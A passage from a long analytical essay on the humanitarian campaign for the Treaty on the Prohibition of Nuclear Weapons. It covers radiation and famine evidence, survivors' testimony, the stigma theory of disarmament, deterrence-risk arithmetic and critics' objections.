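The leukaemias began about two years after the bombings and the excess of solid cancers about ten years after. Kamiya and colleagues report that someone who received 1 Gy at age 30 was about 42% more likely to die of a solid cancer at 70. But 80% of the people studied received less than a tenth of that dose, so the totals are fairly low. The study also doesn't include anyone who died before 1950. Even allowing for that, and for survivors outside the study, the bombs killed far more people in 1945 than through cancer afterwards.

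Campaigners sometimes claim more than these results support. IPPNW (2026), the international doctors' federation, told the ban treaty's first Review Conference that women who survived the bombings had borne more children with disabilities. The evidence supports this for children who were in the womb in August 1945, since radiation between the 8th and 25th weeks of pregnancy raised the risk of intellectual disability. But the foundation has followed about 77,000 children whom survivors conceived later and has so far found no inherited harm. IPPNW also attributed about a million cancer deaths worldwide to nuclear testing. Nobody could have counted these deaths directly, so such totals come from multiplying a very small estimated risk by a very large population.

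### Why doctors said they could not cope

Long before Oslo, doctors had argued that medicine had little capacity to respond to a nuclear attack. In 1962 a group of Boston physicians described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* what an attack would do to their city, and concluded that the profession could offer little except prevention. Kati Juva, the Finnish neurologist who spoke for IPPNW in 2026, made the same argument.

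She told the delegates that the bomb destroyed 42 of Hiroshima's 45 hospitals, and that the Nagasaki bomb killed some 900 staff, students and patients at the university hospital. By estimates the Red Cross has used, 270 of Hiroshima's 300 doctors and 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses were killed or injured. Marcel Junod, the first foreign doctor to work in the city, arrived with medical supplies on 8 September, more than a month after the bombing. Jakob Kellenberger drew on Junod's account in the 2010 speech that helped start the humanitarian initiative.

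A nuclear bomb destroys the hospitals that could save many of the people it irradiates. A UN scientific committee estimates that a dose of about 2.5 Gy kills half of the people who receive it if they get no medical help. With adequate care, the dose that kills half is 5 Gy or more, so a working hospital could save many people who receive doses between the two.

Outside agencies were not ready to fill the gap. John Borrie and Tim Caughley studied the UN relief system for UNIDIR in 2014 and found no specific plans for a nuclear detonation. *Protecting humanity from the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons*, an article in the Red Cross's journal, treats this incapacity as one reason policymakers turned towards prohibition.

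Juva said that no health system could respond meaningfully to even a single detonation. That claim is well supported for an explosion over a city, but too strong for one at sea or over a remote base. Preparation can also save some lives. Sheltering can protect people downwind from fallout, though it does not help people with burns. American emergency planners advise spending at least the first day in a basement or in the middle of a large building, because fallout loses most of its strength quickly.

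### Famine in countries that no bomb has hit

A large enough war might also starve people far from any target. Burning cities would send up soot, and the heat of the fires could lift some of it above the rain clouds. Sunlight would warm the soot, making it rise further and spread around the world. The ground would be colder for several years, harvests would shrink, and countries that normally export food would keep it.

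In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* how many people a nuclear war would leave without food. In their smallest scenario, a war fought with 100 weapons of about Hiroshima's size, the number is roughly 255 million by the end of the second year. It rises to about 2 billion with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, and to more than 5 billion in a war between the United States and Russia. These estimates assume that international trade in food stops. IPPNW made similar claims at the Review Conference, including that more than 95% of Finns would lack adequate nutrition within two years.

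Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise high enough. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, modelled the fires in a 100-weapon war and found that most of the soot stayed low and washed out, with little effect on the climate. Robock and two colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a thinly built American suburb rather than a dense South Asian city. A group at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, concluded in 2020 that the result depends heavily on how much there is to burn. The 1945 bombings cannot settle the dispute, because nobody measured the soot from Hiroshima, which burned in a firestorm, or from Nagasaki, which did not.

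The famine estimates are therefore much less certain than the casualty figures for a single city. Humanitarian advocates can show without them that a detonation would overwhelm the hospitals, but they need something like these estimates to show that a war between two distant powers could kill people in Costa Rica, which is a large part of why Costa Rica should have a say.

An independent UN scientific panel is now studying the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand proposed it in 2024, and 144 states voted for it, including China and eight NATO members, by UNA-UK's count. France, Russia and Britain voted against it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, France and Britain reportedly tried and failed to get the rest of NATO to do the same. Britain argued that everyone already knew a nuclear war would be devastating, much as American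 officials had said about the Oslo conference. That is a fair point about the effects on a single city, but a weaker one about the effects on the climate, for which published estimates range from almost no effect to billions of deaths.

The panel has 21 members and is chaired by the physicist Ana María Cetto Kramis. The mandate in UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* requires it to study effects on climate, farming, health and economies from the first days to decades after a nuclear war, and to report in 2027. The last such United Nations study was in 1988. The deputy chair is Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb as a small child. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports that he hopes to show the nuclear states that such a war "would annihilate the human race". Even the highest famine estimates don't support that conclusion,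 and governments that dislike the report may well quote his claim against the panel.

### How survivors became witnesses

For years most survivors said little in public. The American occupation authorities censored writing about the bombings, and many survivors hid their past because employers and prospective in-laws were afraid of radiation sickness. American doctors examined survivors for the study that the foundation later took over, but did not treat them, which caused lasting resentment.

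In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Millions of Japanese signed petitions against the bomb. In August 1956 survivors' groups met in Nagasaki and founded Nihon Hidankyo, the Japan Confederation of A- and H-Bomb Sufferers Organizations. It demanded the abolition of nuclear weapons and compensation from the Japanese state, which had started the war. Members began to tell their stories in schools and abroad. One of them, Senji Yamaguchi, addressed a UN special session on disarmament in 1982.

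The three humanitarian conferences gave this practice a regular place in diplomacy. Terumi Tanaka, who was 13 when Nagasaki was bombed, spoke at Oslo. The speakers at Nayarit included Setsuko Thurlow, who was a 13-year-old schoolgirl when Hiroshima was bombed, and Toshiki Fujimori, who was 16 months old and on his mother's back when the bomb fell. One of his sisters died in the city centre. He remembered none of this, so his testimony was largely the account his mother had repeated to her children every August.

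People from the test sites also spoke at Vienna. Sue Coleman-Haseldine, an Aboriginal woman from South Australia, described growing up near the British tests, and Abacca Anjain-Maddison spoke for the Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 bombs. Michelle Thomas had lived downwind of the Nevada site. The best-known witness for Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out 456 tests, is Karipbek Kuyukov, a painter who was born without arms near the test site and has campaigned with the Kazakh government's support.

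Testimony matters more for these communities than for Hiroshima because they had no comparable study, and the governments that held the measurements kept them secret. Nobody can prove that a test caused a particular person's illness, including Kuyukov's. *Survivors, Experts Call for Inclusive, Community-Centered Nuclear Justice at UN Forum* (Karim, 2026) reports that a speaker at a UN event that December had heard the same themes from survivors everywhere, including secrecy, denial and a burden that fell on the victims.

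Survivors also spoke during the 2017 treaty negotiations. On the opening day, Fujimori said that as a Japanese survivor he was heartbroken that his government would not take part. The first draft, in May, already mentioned the "suffering" of the hibakusha and of people affected by testing, and the final preamble calls that suffering "unacceptable". In June, Karina Lester read out a joint statement from Indigenous organisations, and the final preamble also recognises the disproportionate effect of nuclear activities on Indigenous peoples.

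### What a witness can establish

ICAN's teaching material includes a photograph of Toru and Aiko Ikemoto, who were seven and nine and about a kilometre from the Hiroshima hypocentre when the bomb exploded. Within days their hair began to fall out and their gums bled. Both recovered, but Toru died at 11 and Aiko at 29. ICAN attributes their deaths to delayed effects of radiation. The survivor study could not confirm this in either case, because it can estimate that radiation caused 94 of 192 leukaemias but cannot identify which 94. A brother or sister giving testimony can name the person they believe radiation killed, and few delegates would respond by disputing the statistics.

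The humanitarian framing treated survivors as experts, along with doctors. A retired schoolteacher from Hiroshima knows more than anyone else present about what it is like to be under a nuclear explosion. Supporters of deterrence theory can always answer one scenario with another, since the attacks they discuss have not happened. But no estimate of probability can change what a survivor describes, because it already happened.

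Survivors sometimes go beyond the limits of this authority. Thurlow, now 94, told the 2026 Review Conference that nuclear deterrence was "utter insanity, illusion and delusion", according to Jiji Press' *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* (2026). She knows better than any strategist what happens if deterrence fails, but she cannot judge from her experience how likely it is to fail, or whether the world would have had fewer wars without it.

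### Three complaints about the testimony

Some historians, and many people in the countries that Japan invaded, object that the story starts too late. An account that begins at 8:15 a.m. on 6 August leaves out the massacres in China, the colonial rule of Korea and Hiroshima's role as a military port, so Japan appears only as a victim.

Official commemoration was open to this charge for decades, although Hiroshima's mayor apologised in the 1991 peace declaration for Japan's conduct in Asia and the Pacific. The charge fits Nihon Hidankyo less well. "Nuclear weapons were used because we went to war," its secretary-general, Jiro Hamasumi, told the NPT parties in May (Jiji Press, *Hidankyo Official Calls A-Bombs Devil's Weapons in NPT Speech*, 2026). The head of its Tokyo affiliate told DW that Japan's current military buildup made his blood boil. Radiation also harms a child in the same way whichever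 government started the war.

The neglect of Korean survivors is harder to answer. Tens of thousands of Koreans were in the two cities, many of them as forced labourers, and some estimates put their dead as high as 40,000. Hiroshima's memorial to them stood outside the Peace Park until 1999. In 1974 the Japanese government stopped paying allowances to survivors who lived abroad, and it reversed this policy only in 2003, after losing in court. Tanaka did mention survivors in Korea in his 2024 Nobel lecture, and the treaty's preamble uses "hibakusha" without regard to nationality. Still, the survivors diplomats have heard from are overwhelmingly Japanese.

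Testifying is also hard on the survivors, who have to describe the worst day of their lives to strangers again and again. They do it voluntarily, and many say they owe it to the dead. But the campaign has relied heavily on a small number of very old people, and Thurlow was still addressing conferences in New York at 94.

### Fewer and fewer witnesses

Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. The Norwegian committee credited the survivors with helping to create the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Japan's latest count at the time was 106,825 officially recognised survivors, according to The Japan Times (2024). By the end of March 2026 there were 91,105, with an average age of 86.66, according to Jiji Press' *Number of Hibakusha Drops to 91,100*. The total peaked at 372,264 in 1981.

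In April 2025, only 29 survivors were still able and willing to speak in public for Hiroshima's city programme, The Japan Times found. The city has trained about 240 "memory keepers", who did not experience the bombing themselves but learn a survivor's story and tell it on that person's behalf.

Some of the movement's leaders are already in a similar position. Hamasumi, who is 80, and Hideto Matsuura, one of three survivors whom Nihon Hidankyo sent to New York for the Review Conference, were both in the womb in August 1945. *Japan A-Bomb Survivors to Attend Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026) recounts that Matsuura thought of himself as a survivor's child until the head of a local group told him that he was a victim too. He got his certificate at 31. Survivors like these can describe living with the bomb's effects, but they don't remember the explosion.

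Nihon Hidankyo has spent about a decade discussing whether to hand over to the second generation or dissolve. According to Adnkronos' *Aging of Hibakusha Puts Nihon Hidankyo at Crossroads*, its members gave themselves one more year at their 2026 general meeting and intend to decide at the next one.

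## The case for prohibiting the weapons before their owners agree

Most supporters of the TPNW expected survivors' testimony to persuade governments without nuclear weapons, rather than the nuclear-armed states directly. They think a treaty among those governments could eventually lead the nuclear-armed states to disarm. Beatrice Fihn, who ran ICAN during the negotiations, conceded in *Support a Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* that banning the weapons is different from eliminating them, but thought a ban could catalyze disarmament over the coming decades. The South African political scientist Joelien Pretorius (2017) calls stigmatizing the weapons political work and eliminating them technical work. Non-nuclear states can start the political work by themselves.

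### Five steps from evidence to disarmament

An early version of the theory appears in *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013) by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. Fihn, John Borrie, Nick Ritchie and the Belgian political scientist Tom Sauer supplied other parts. The combined argument has five steps, each depending on the one before.

| Step | What has to be true | What would count as failure |
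|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm to people removes the weapon's prestige | Officials and voters in armed states judge weapons partly by what they do to people | Leaders go on boasting of their arsenals and pay no price for it |
| A treaty turns that judgement into law | Governments that reject a treaty still feel some pressure from it | Armed states ignore the treaty, and other governments treat this as normal |
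| The law makes banks, parliaments and umbrella states justify their part | These bodies answer to people who care about the law | Banks keep investing, and umbrella governments stay out without losing votes |
| Possession costs more in lost cooperation and status | The owners need the partners who withdraw | Owners replace lost lenders, ports and partners cheaply |
| Owners disarm and join when circumstances allow | The cost comes to outweigh the security that owners see in the weapons | Tension falls or a sympathetic government takes office, and the arsenal stays |

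The sociologist Erving Goffman defined a stigma as an attribute that deeply discredits whoever has it. *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) applies his work to nuclear weapons. Goffman argued that no attribute is discrediting in itself. A society decides which differences to hold against people, and the stigma works only on those who share that society's standards. Many leaders of nuclear-armed states, however, take pride in their weapons. In 2015 Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote that without its Trident submarine-based nuclear missiles, Britain would become "a kind of military capon" (a castrated cockerel).

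Fihn answered in a 2017 article in the journal *Survival* that governments care about their identity in the world, and that a weapon others find unacceptable can clash with it. As Borrie describes it, the humanitarian lens applies standards that governments already use for other weapons, such as whether they do lasting harm to civilians or make soldiers suffer unnecessarily. Sauer and Reveraert add that the nuclear-weapon states accepted the humanitarian clause of 2010, which suggests some shared standards. But the clause was about using nuclear weapons rather than possessing them. Nina Tannenwald, who studied why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, found that its leaders came to think they should not actually use them but were unwilling to give up deterrence.

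Supporters want the judgement written into law partly to remove an excuse for keeping the weapons. In 2007 Tony Blair, then prime minister, said that the NPT made Britain's right to possess nuclear weapons "absolutely clear". The TPNW does not bind Britain, but the campaign group Article 36 expected that British ministers would have to explain why they rejected the kind of ban that already applied to poison gas. In a 2017 chapter for the European Leadership Network, Ritchie writes that disarmament diplomacy used to try to change the owners' policies, and now tries to change the legal and moral environment around them until those policies face a "crisis of legitimacy".

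On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join and said, correctly, that their legal obligations had not changed. The theory therefore depends on the treaty putting social pressure on states it does not legally bind, as the political scientist Adam Bower argues the landmine ban has done. Laura Considine, who has studied the treaty's chances of strengthening the norm, thinks its supporters need to challenge the existing institutions of nuclear governance more strongly if they want to delegitimize possession. For instance, the TPNW's preamble calls the NPT, the treaty Blair was relying on, a cornerstone.

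### Banks, ports and allies

Divestment is the most concrete part of the theory. A 2013 survey by ICAN and the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi found that 298 financial institutions had invested about $314 billion in 27 companies that produce or maintain nuclear weapons. Some of these institutions were in Austria, Ireland and South Africa, which later joined the TPNW. Supporters expect customers to leave banks that invest in such companies, the banks to sell their holdings to protect their reputations, and the companies to reconsider working on nuclear weapons. KBC, Belgium's largest bank, sold all its holdings in these companies in 2018 and referred explicitly to the treaty. But other investors can buy the shares, and governments, which pay for most of the work, can offer contractors better terms.

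Parliaments can also force a government to explain itself. The Dutch petition for a ban led to a debate of more than four hours in April 2016, which the foreign minister attended.

Article 36 wanted the treaty to prohibit investment explicitly, and expected members to bar nuclear weapons from passing through their territory and ports. Under the final text, whether investment and transit are prohibited depends on how each member interprets the ban on assistance.

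Withdrawing military cooperation might hurt an armed state more, but usually only an ally has much cooperation to withdraw. New Zealand tried something similar in the 1980s when it closed its ports to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The United States suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand in 1986. New Zealand kept the policy, but the dispute hurt it more than it hurt the United States.

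A defence of the ban from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) accepts that American allies may feel the effects first, and does not treat this as a flaw. It describes the ban's purpose as delegitimizing the nuclear part of the alliances while leaving the security guarantees in place. Opponents object that the pressure falls only on democracies.

### Which owner would go first?

Britain is the nuclear-armed state most likely to disarm first, according to Sauer and Pretorius (2014) in *Nuclear weapons and the humanitarian approach*. They openly support disarmament and describe their article as a contribution to it. They argue that British disarmament would have what they call a domino effect in reverse, making it easier for states that keep nuclear weapons mainly for prestige, such as France, to follow.

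Four years later, Sauer and Reveraert pointed to Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, who had said he would never use nuclear weapons. But Labour's 2017 manifesto supported renewing Trident even under Corbyn. He lost the 2019 election, and Labour returned to power in 2024 promising to keep the submarines. A prime minister who wanted to disarm would therefore have faced resistance from his own party, the armed forces and the companies that build the system.

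South Africa is the supporters' best example of an owner that gave up its weapons. According to Archbishop Desmond Tutu, President F. W. de Klerk, who ordered them destroyed, called disarmament an essential part of the country's passage from pariah to accepted member of the family of nations. The wish for acceptance evidently mattered, but South Africa was a pariah because of apartheid. De Klerk disclosed the bombs only in 1993, after they had been destroyed. The country also faced less danger by then, because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola as it disarmed.

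Recent events count against the last step, at least for now. Leaders of countries with powerful enemies have concluded from the war in Ukraine that they should rely more on nuclear deterrence, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*. Supporters can fairly answer that their theory covers decades and that circumstances change, but unless they set a time limit, no refusal to disarm could count against the theory.

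Sauer and Reveraert describe four ways in which an owner can deflect a stigma:

- **Avoidance:** Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and the armed states stayed away from the treaty negotiations.
- **Rejection:** The owner denies that the stigma applies to it, as the American, British and French statement did.
- **Counter-stigmatization:** The owner presents the weapons as serving a higher purpose, such as national survival or international order.
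- **Evasion:** The owner blames someone else. India points to China and Pakistan, and Pakistan points to India.

The list is useful, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both silence and boasting can count as reactions to stigma. Israel's silence, for example, began in the 1960s and also helped it avoid a confrontation with Washington. It would be better evidence of stigma if an owner gave up something it values, such as a new warhead or a basing agreement, and cited the humanitarian case as its reason.

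### Why they did not wait

Supporters saw the absence of the nuclear-armed states as partly an advantage, because states outside the talks could not block them. Article 36 (2014) welcomed the participation of all states but argued that a treaty without the armed ones would still have significant practical effects. The alternative was the step-by-step approach, in which armed states negotiate successive reductions as security conditions allow. *Nuclear disarmament and the humanitarian initiative* (Ritchie, 2014) quotes a Brazilian ambassador, Antonio Guerreiro, who said that the world "has always been and will always be" unstable and argued that disarmament will never happen if it has to wait for lasting peace.

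Sauer and Pretorius also criticise the record of step-by-step reductions. The number of deployed American and Russian strategic warheads had fallen by about half every ten years, and they calculated that even at that pace the two countries would still have more than 100 in 2050. Treaties also came with new weapons, because American presidents needed the support of the armed services and the Senate. Barack Obama, for example, won Republican votes for the New START treaty of 2010 by agreeing to modernise the arsenal.

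A deeper problem, according to Pretorius, is that arms control leaves deterrence in place. If governments restrict their weapons too tightly, an enemy may stop believing that they would use them. The states negotiating limits therefore have a reason to keep them loose.

A ban would shift the burden of proof to the weapons' owners, who would have to justify possessing them. According to *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, the treaty's supporters, who had previously been bystanders, see it as an act of self-empowerment.

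Supporters also claim that prohibition came before elimination for other weapons, which is loosely true of chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using poison gas and germ weapons but allowed states to keep them, and the major powers built up stocks for decades. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of what they had. Both then helped negotiate the 1993 ban on possession, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2023.

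The United States chose on its own to give up its biological weapons in 1969, before the 1972 convention banned possession. The Soviet Union joined that convention and secretly expanded its programme. Sauer and Pretorius themselves classify the biological and chemical conventions as traditional arms control, so neither is a precedent for a ban written without the states that own the weapons.

The landmine and cluster munition bans are closer precedents for the TPNW, since the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. But Britain, France and Germany joined those bans even though they had stocks of the weapons, whereas no nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW. The stigma against a weapon can also weaken when a country feels threatened. In 2025, five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

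Article 36 also cites the NPT as a precedent. China and France joined it more than 20 years after it was written and became prominent supporters, but the treaty had not required them to disarm first.

### Deterrence has to work every time

Supporters also argue that deterrence is too risky even for the countries that rely on it. Fihn writes that nuclear weapons can be said to deter war only until deterrence fails, "which, one day, it will". ICAN's *Let's Be Realists* (2020) similarly claims that unless governments eliminate the weapons, "sooner or later they will be used".

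The reasoning behind such claims is about small risks adding up. Let r be the chance that deterrence fails in a given year, meaning that somebody uses at least one nuclear weapon in war. Suppose r is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n years is then (1 − r)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 1% and n is 50, the chance of avoiding failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and the chance of failure is about 39%.

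| Chance of failure in one year | Chance of failure within 50 years | Chance of failure within 100 years | Chance of 80 years without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | 2% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 92% |

Nobody knows the value of r. Researchers usually estimate the rate of a rare event by counting how often it has happened, but in the 80 years since Nagasaki the count is zero. As the last column shows, that record would be very unlikely if r were 5%, but would occur nearly half the time if r were 1%. Researchers cannot use it to distinguish confidently between 1% and 0.1%, although the two rates imply very different futures.

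Near misses provide some further evidence, but people disagree about what they show. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Analysts who think another officer would have reported an attack, and that the leadership would have believed it, will estimate a higher r than those who think the leadership would have waited for radar to confirm the warning.

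The assumption that each year's risk is independent is doubtful too. Danger is concentrated in crises, and two weeks in October 1962 may have carried more risk than the decade that followed. Governments also learn, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis. New technology can increase the risk again. ICAN thinks the risk is growing, partly because military use of artificial intelligence speeds up warfare.

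These doubts matter for the claim that failure is inevitable, because a fixed yearly risk above zero makes failure certain if the weapons exist for long enough, but a falling risk may not. If the yearly risk began at 1% and shrank by a tenth of its value each year, the total risk would stay below 10% forever. Fihn's "one day, it will" assumes that the yearly risk never falls towards zero quickly enough to make failure avoidable. That assumption is reasonable given how often people and machines make mistakes, but nobody has proved it.

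Sauer and Pretorius find another weakness in deterrence, its credibility, which is p in the inequality at the start. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, later said he had advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons. Each such admission lowers p. The stronger the taboo against using the weapons, the less anyone should believe the threat. Leaders who want to restore p have to seem more willing to use them, and Pretorius cites Richard Nixon's "madman theory", the idea of appearing unstable enough to do it. On its own, however, this point shows that a taboo weakens deterrence, which would worry a supporter of deterrence as much as an opponent.

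The moral objection to deterrence does not depend on the value of r, because it holds that the threat would be wrong even if it worked every time. Peace and Health Blog's *Stigmatize, prohibit, eliminate* (2017) describes deterrence as a threat of indiscriminate harm to both the enemy and the rest of humanity, and calls it "nuclear terrorism".

### From a humanitarian argument to a security argument

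Critics often said that the humanitarian movement ignored security. Canada told the 2014 Vienna conference that a ban that did not take security into account would bring disarmament no closer. Williams (2017), in *Prohibition and Its Discontents*, cited that statement against Fihn, who had argued that the real obstacle was the perception that nuclear weapons are central to security. Williams replied that many governments have to balance security against ethics and cannot dismiss either.

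The treaty's members responded by talking about their own security. At their first meeting, in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they condemned all nuclear threats, explicit or implicit. At the second, in late 2023, they asked Austria to lead consultations on members' security concerns. The consultations were to set out how other countries' nuclear weapons endanger the members, and to compare the evidence on consequences and risks with the assumptions behind deterrence.

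In the political declaration from their third meeting, held in New York in March 2025, the treaty's members argued that deterrence depends on the existence of nuclear risk, and that this risk threatens everyone's survival. A government that relies on deterrence accepts some chance of catastrophe in return for protection. Ireland, which belongs to no nuclear alliance, shares that risk but had no say in accepting it. Its government can therefore object on grounds of national security, the same grounds on which France defends its arsenal.

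Supporters of deterrence can answer that Ireland also benefits if the weapons prevent a war between the major powers. In his 2021 history, Kmentt puts the burden of proof on them. He argues that researchers have good evidence of what a detonation does to a city, while the belief that deterrence will keep working rests on assumptions nobody can verify. But this uncertainty also affects the members' argument. Nobody knows how many wars nuclear weapons have prevented, and without an estimate the members cannot show that they would be safer if the weapons were gone.

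## The case against the ban

Few opponents of the TPNW dispute what doctors and survivors have said about a detonation, but they draw different conclusions from it. The nuclear-armed states and their allies believe that the weapons prevent war and that a ban would weaken this protection. Other critics want disarmament as much as ICAN does, but some think the campaign wasted a good opportunity and others think it did not go far enough.

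### Why deterrence depends on horror

The United States, Britain and France rejected the treaty in a joint statement on 7 July 2017. TASS, the Russian news agency, reported that they called deterrence "essential to keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years". North Korea had tested its first intercontinental missile three days earlier, and the three governments accused the treaty's supporters of disregarding such threats, according to NTV's *US, Britain, France say nuclear ban treaty 'disregards realities'* (2017).

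NATO rejected the treaty that September, on the day it opened for signature. NATO members had agreed in 2010 that it would remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons existed. In December 2022, ten months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, Presidents Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron said jointly that the treaty did not reflect the worsening security environment.

The deterrence inequality, p × 1,000 > 10, shows the reasoning behind these statements. The 1,000 is what the attacker would lose if the other side retaliated, including the burns, the radiation sickness and the wrecked hospitals. If shelters and new medicines cut that loss to 100, the attacker would have to think retaliation more than 10% likely to be deterred, instead of more than 1%. On this view, the harm described at Oslo explains why nobody has dared to start a nuclear war.

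Supporters of deterrence also appeal to history. The great powers fought two world wars within 31 years, and the second killed about 70 million people. The United States and the Soviet Union then spent four decades as enemies without fighting each other openly.

But something other than nuclear weapons may have kept the peace. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War, and the two powers' satisfaction with what they had won in it, would have been enough to prevent another. The peace may also be too short to count as evidence. Aaron Clauset, who studied the size and timing of wars between states since 1823, calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from an ordinary lull.

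Even if deterrence has prevented wars, it could still cost more lives than it saves. Suppose that without nuclear weapons a war on the scale of the Second World War would break out once every 50 years and kill 70 million people, an average of 1.4 million deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons prevent every such war. They then save lives on balance only if

q × N < 1.4 million,

where q is the yearly chance of a nuclear war and N is the number of people it would kill.

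| Deaths in the nuclear war | Highest yearly chance at which the weapons still save lives | Roughly one war in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.4% | 70 years |
| 1 billion | 0.14% | 700 years |
| 5 billion | 0.028% | 3,600 years |

These assumptions are crude, and the first favors deterrence, but they show why the two sides can disagree about the same record. Eighty years without a nuclear war would be unsurprising at any of these rates. Someone who expects a nuclear war to stay fairly small can accept a risk fifty times higher than someone who expects it to cause a global famine.

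Supporters of the ban also think deterrence itself makes nuclear use more likely. Ritchie (2017) argues that the forces, plans and crisis behaviour governments use to make their threats credible increase this risk. He therefore considers the doctrine of deterrence more dangerous than any particular practice, such as keeping missiles on high alert. That may go too far, because some practices reduce the danger without weakening the threat. For example, a country whose submarines can survive a first strike can wait to check whether a warning is real.

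### How the arsenals shrank

Most of these governments say that they want nuclear disarmament eventually. They prefer the step-by-step approach, and they can point to results.

As Williams describes it, the process is meant to begin when relations between the powers improve and each government reconsiders how many weapons it needs. The governments then negotiate cuts, agree on inspections and carry the cuts out. Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, has explained that the reductions in the START treaties of 1991 and 1993 came after military planners had reassessed the threat and concluded that they could manage with fewer weapons.

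Williams credits this approach with reducing the world's nuclear forces by about 90%, which is slightly too high. The number of warheads has fallen from a peak of more than 70,000 to just over 12,000, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), so the reduction is about 83%. Treaties also account for only part of it. In autumn 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections, and the 1993 START treaty never entered into force. Still, the nuclear-armed states made these cuts themselves, when relations were good, and no prohibition has produced comparable cuts.

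Williams also criticizes the step-by-step approach, which offers a way to get from large arsenals to small ones but not from small ones to none. If two rivals have 5,000 warheads each, ten more hidden by one of them hardly matter, but if both claim to have none, ten hidden warheads could let one dictate terms to the other. Each reduction therefore makes cheating more valuable, and the last weapon is probably the hardest to give up. The approach deals with this only by assuming a dramatic improvement in security.

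She finds other gaps. Governments may want nuclear weapons for purposes besides deterrence, such as destroying a deeply buried bunker. Advocates of the approach also tend to treat the security environment as beyond anyone's control, although the nuclear-armed states do much to shape it. If one of them invades a neighbour, the whole process can stop.

A government that cuts its arsenal when the world seems safer may expand it again if the world comes to seem more dangerous. In 2024 the American defence official Vipin Narang said the United States might have to change the size or makeup of its deployed forces because of the Chinese, Russian and North Korean programmes. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

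According to Africanews, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told reporters at the treaty's Review Conference that such instability makes disarmament more urgent. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who uses tension as an excuse, but it provides no way to persuade a frightened government to disarm.

### Three doubtful assumptions

Williams published her criticism of the ban with a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, the American weapons laboratory. She argues that supporters rely on three doubtful assumptions about how the ban would lead to disarmament: that law drives disarmament, that outsiders can change the behaviour of nuclear-armed states, and that if one such state disarmed, others would follow.

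On the first assumption, Williams finds little evidence in the history of nuclear weapons that legal rules led governments to give them up. The bans that served as models for the TPNW have also had limited effect in wartime. Some governments have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty, and she notes that Russia and Ukraine, which never joined the cluster munitions ban, have reportedly used cluster munitions since 2022.

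Some supporters hope the prohibition will become customary international law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. A customary rule forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they think the law requires it. The American lawyers Mallory Stewart and Newell Highsmith argued in 2018 that the prohibition cannot become customary law while the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons and rely on them for deterrence. The United States, Britain and France also said in their joint statement that they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law. Such objections can have legal effect, because a state that consistently opposes a customary rule while it is forming can usually avoid being bound by it.

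Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat, makes a more modest claim for the treaty. He calls the ban one of many necessary steps and says it gives the nuclear-armed states a legal framework for disarming once they are ready. This claim is easier to defend, but it means that something other than the treaty has to make those states ready. Williams complains that the treaty's supporters do not explain how the ban would interact with other causes of disarmament.

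Some sympathetic governments have not joined the treaty, which supports her doubts about what outsiders can achieve. Sweden and Switzerland voted for it in 2017. A Swedish government report concluded in 2019 that joining would rule out future NATO membership and could harm existing cooperation with the alliance. Sweden stayed out and joined NATO in 2024. The Swiss parliament told the government to join, but the government has repeatedly refused, citing the worsening security environment and a preference for working through the NPT.

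Ritchie replies that nobody can know in advance that the treaty will fail. He points to the landmine ban and the movement against nuclear testing as evidence that campaigns like this can have wider effects. The movement against testing is good evidence that public pressure can affect nuclear-armed states, though weaker evidence that a treaty written without them can. Public alarm about fallout helped produce the 1963 treaty that ended most testing above ground, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated that treaty themselves.

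### Would only the democracies disarm?

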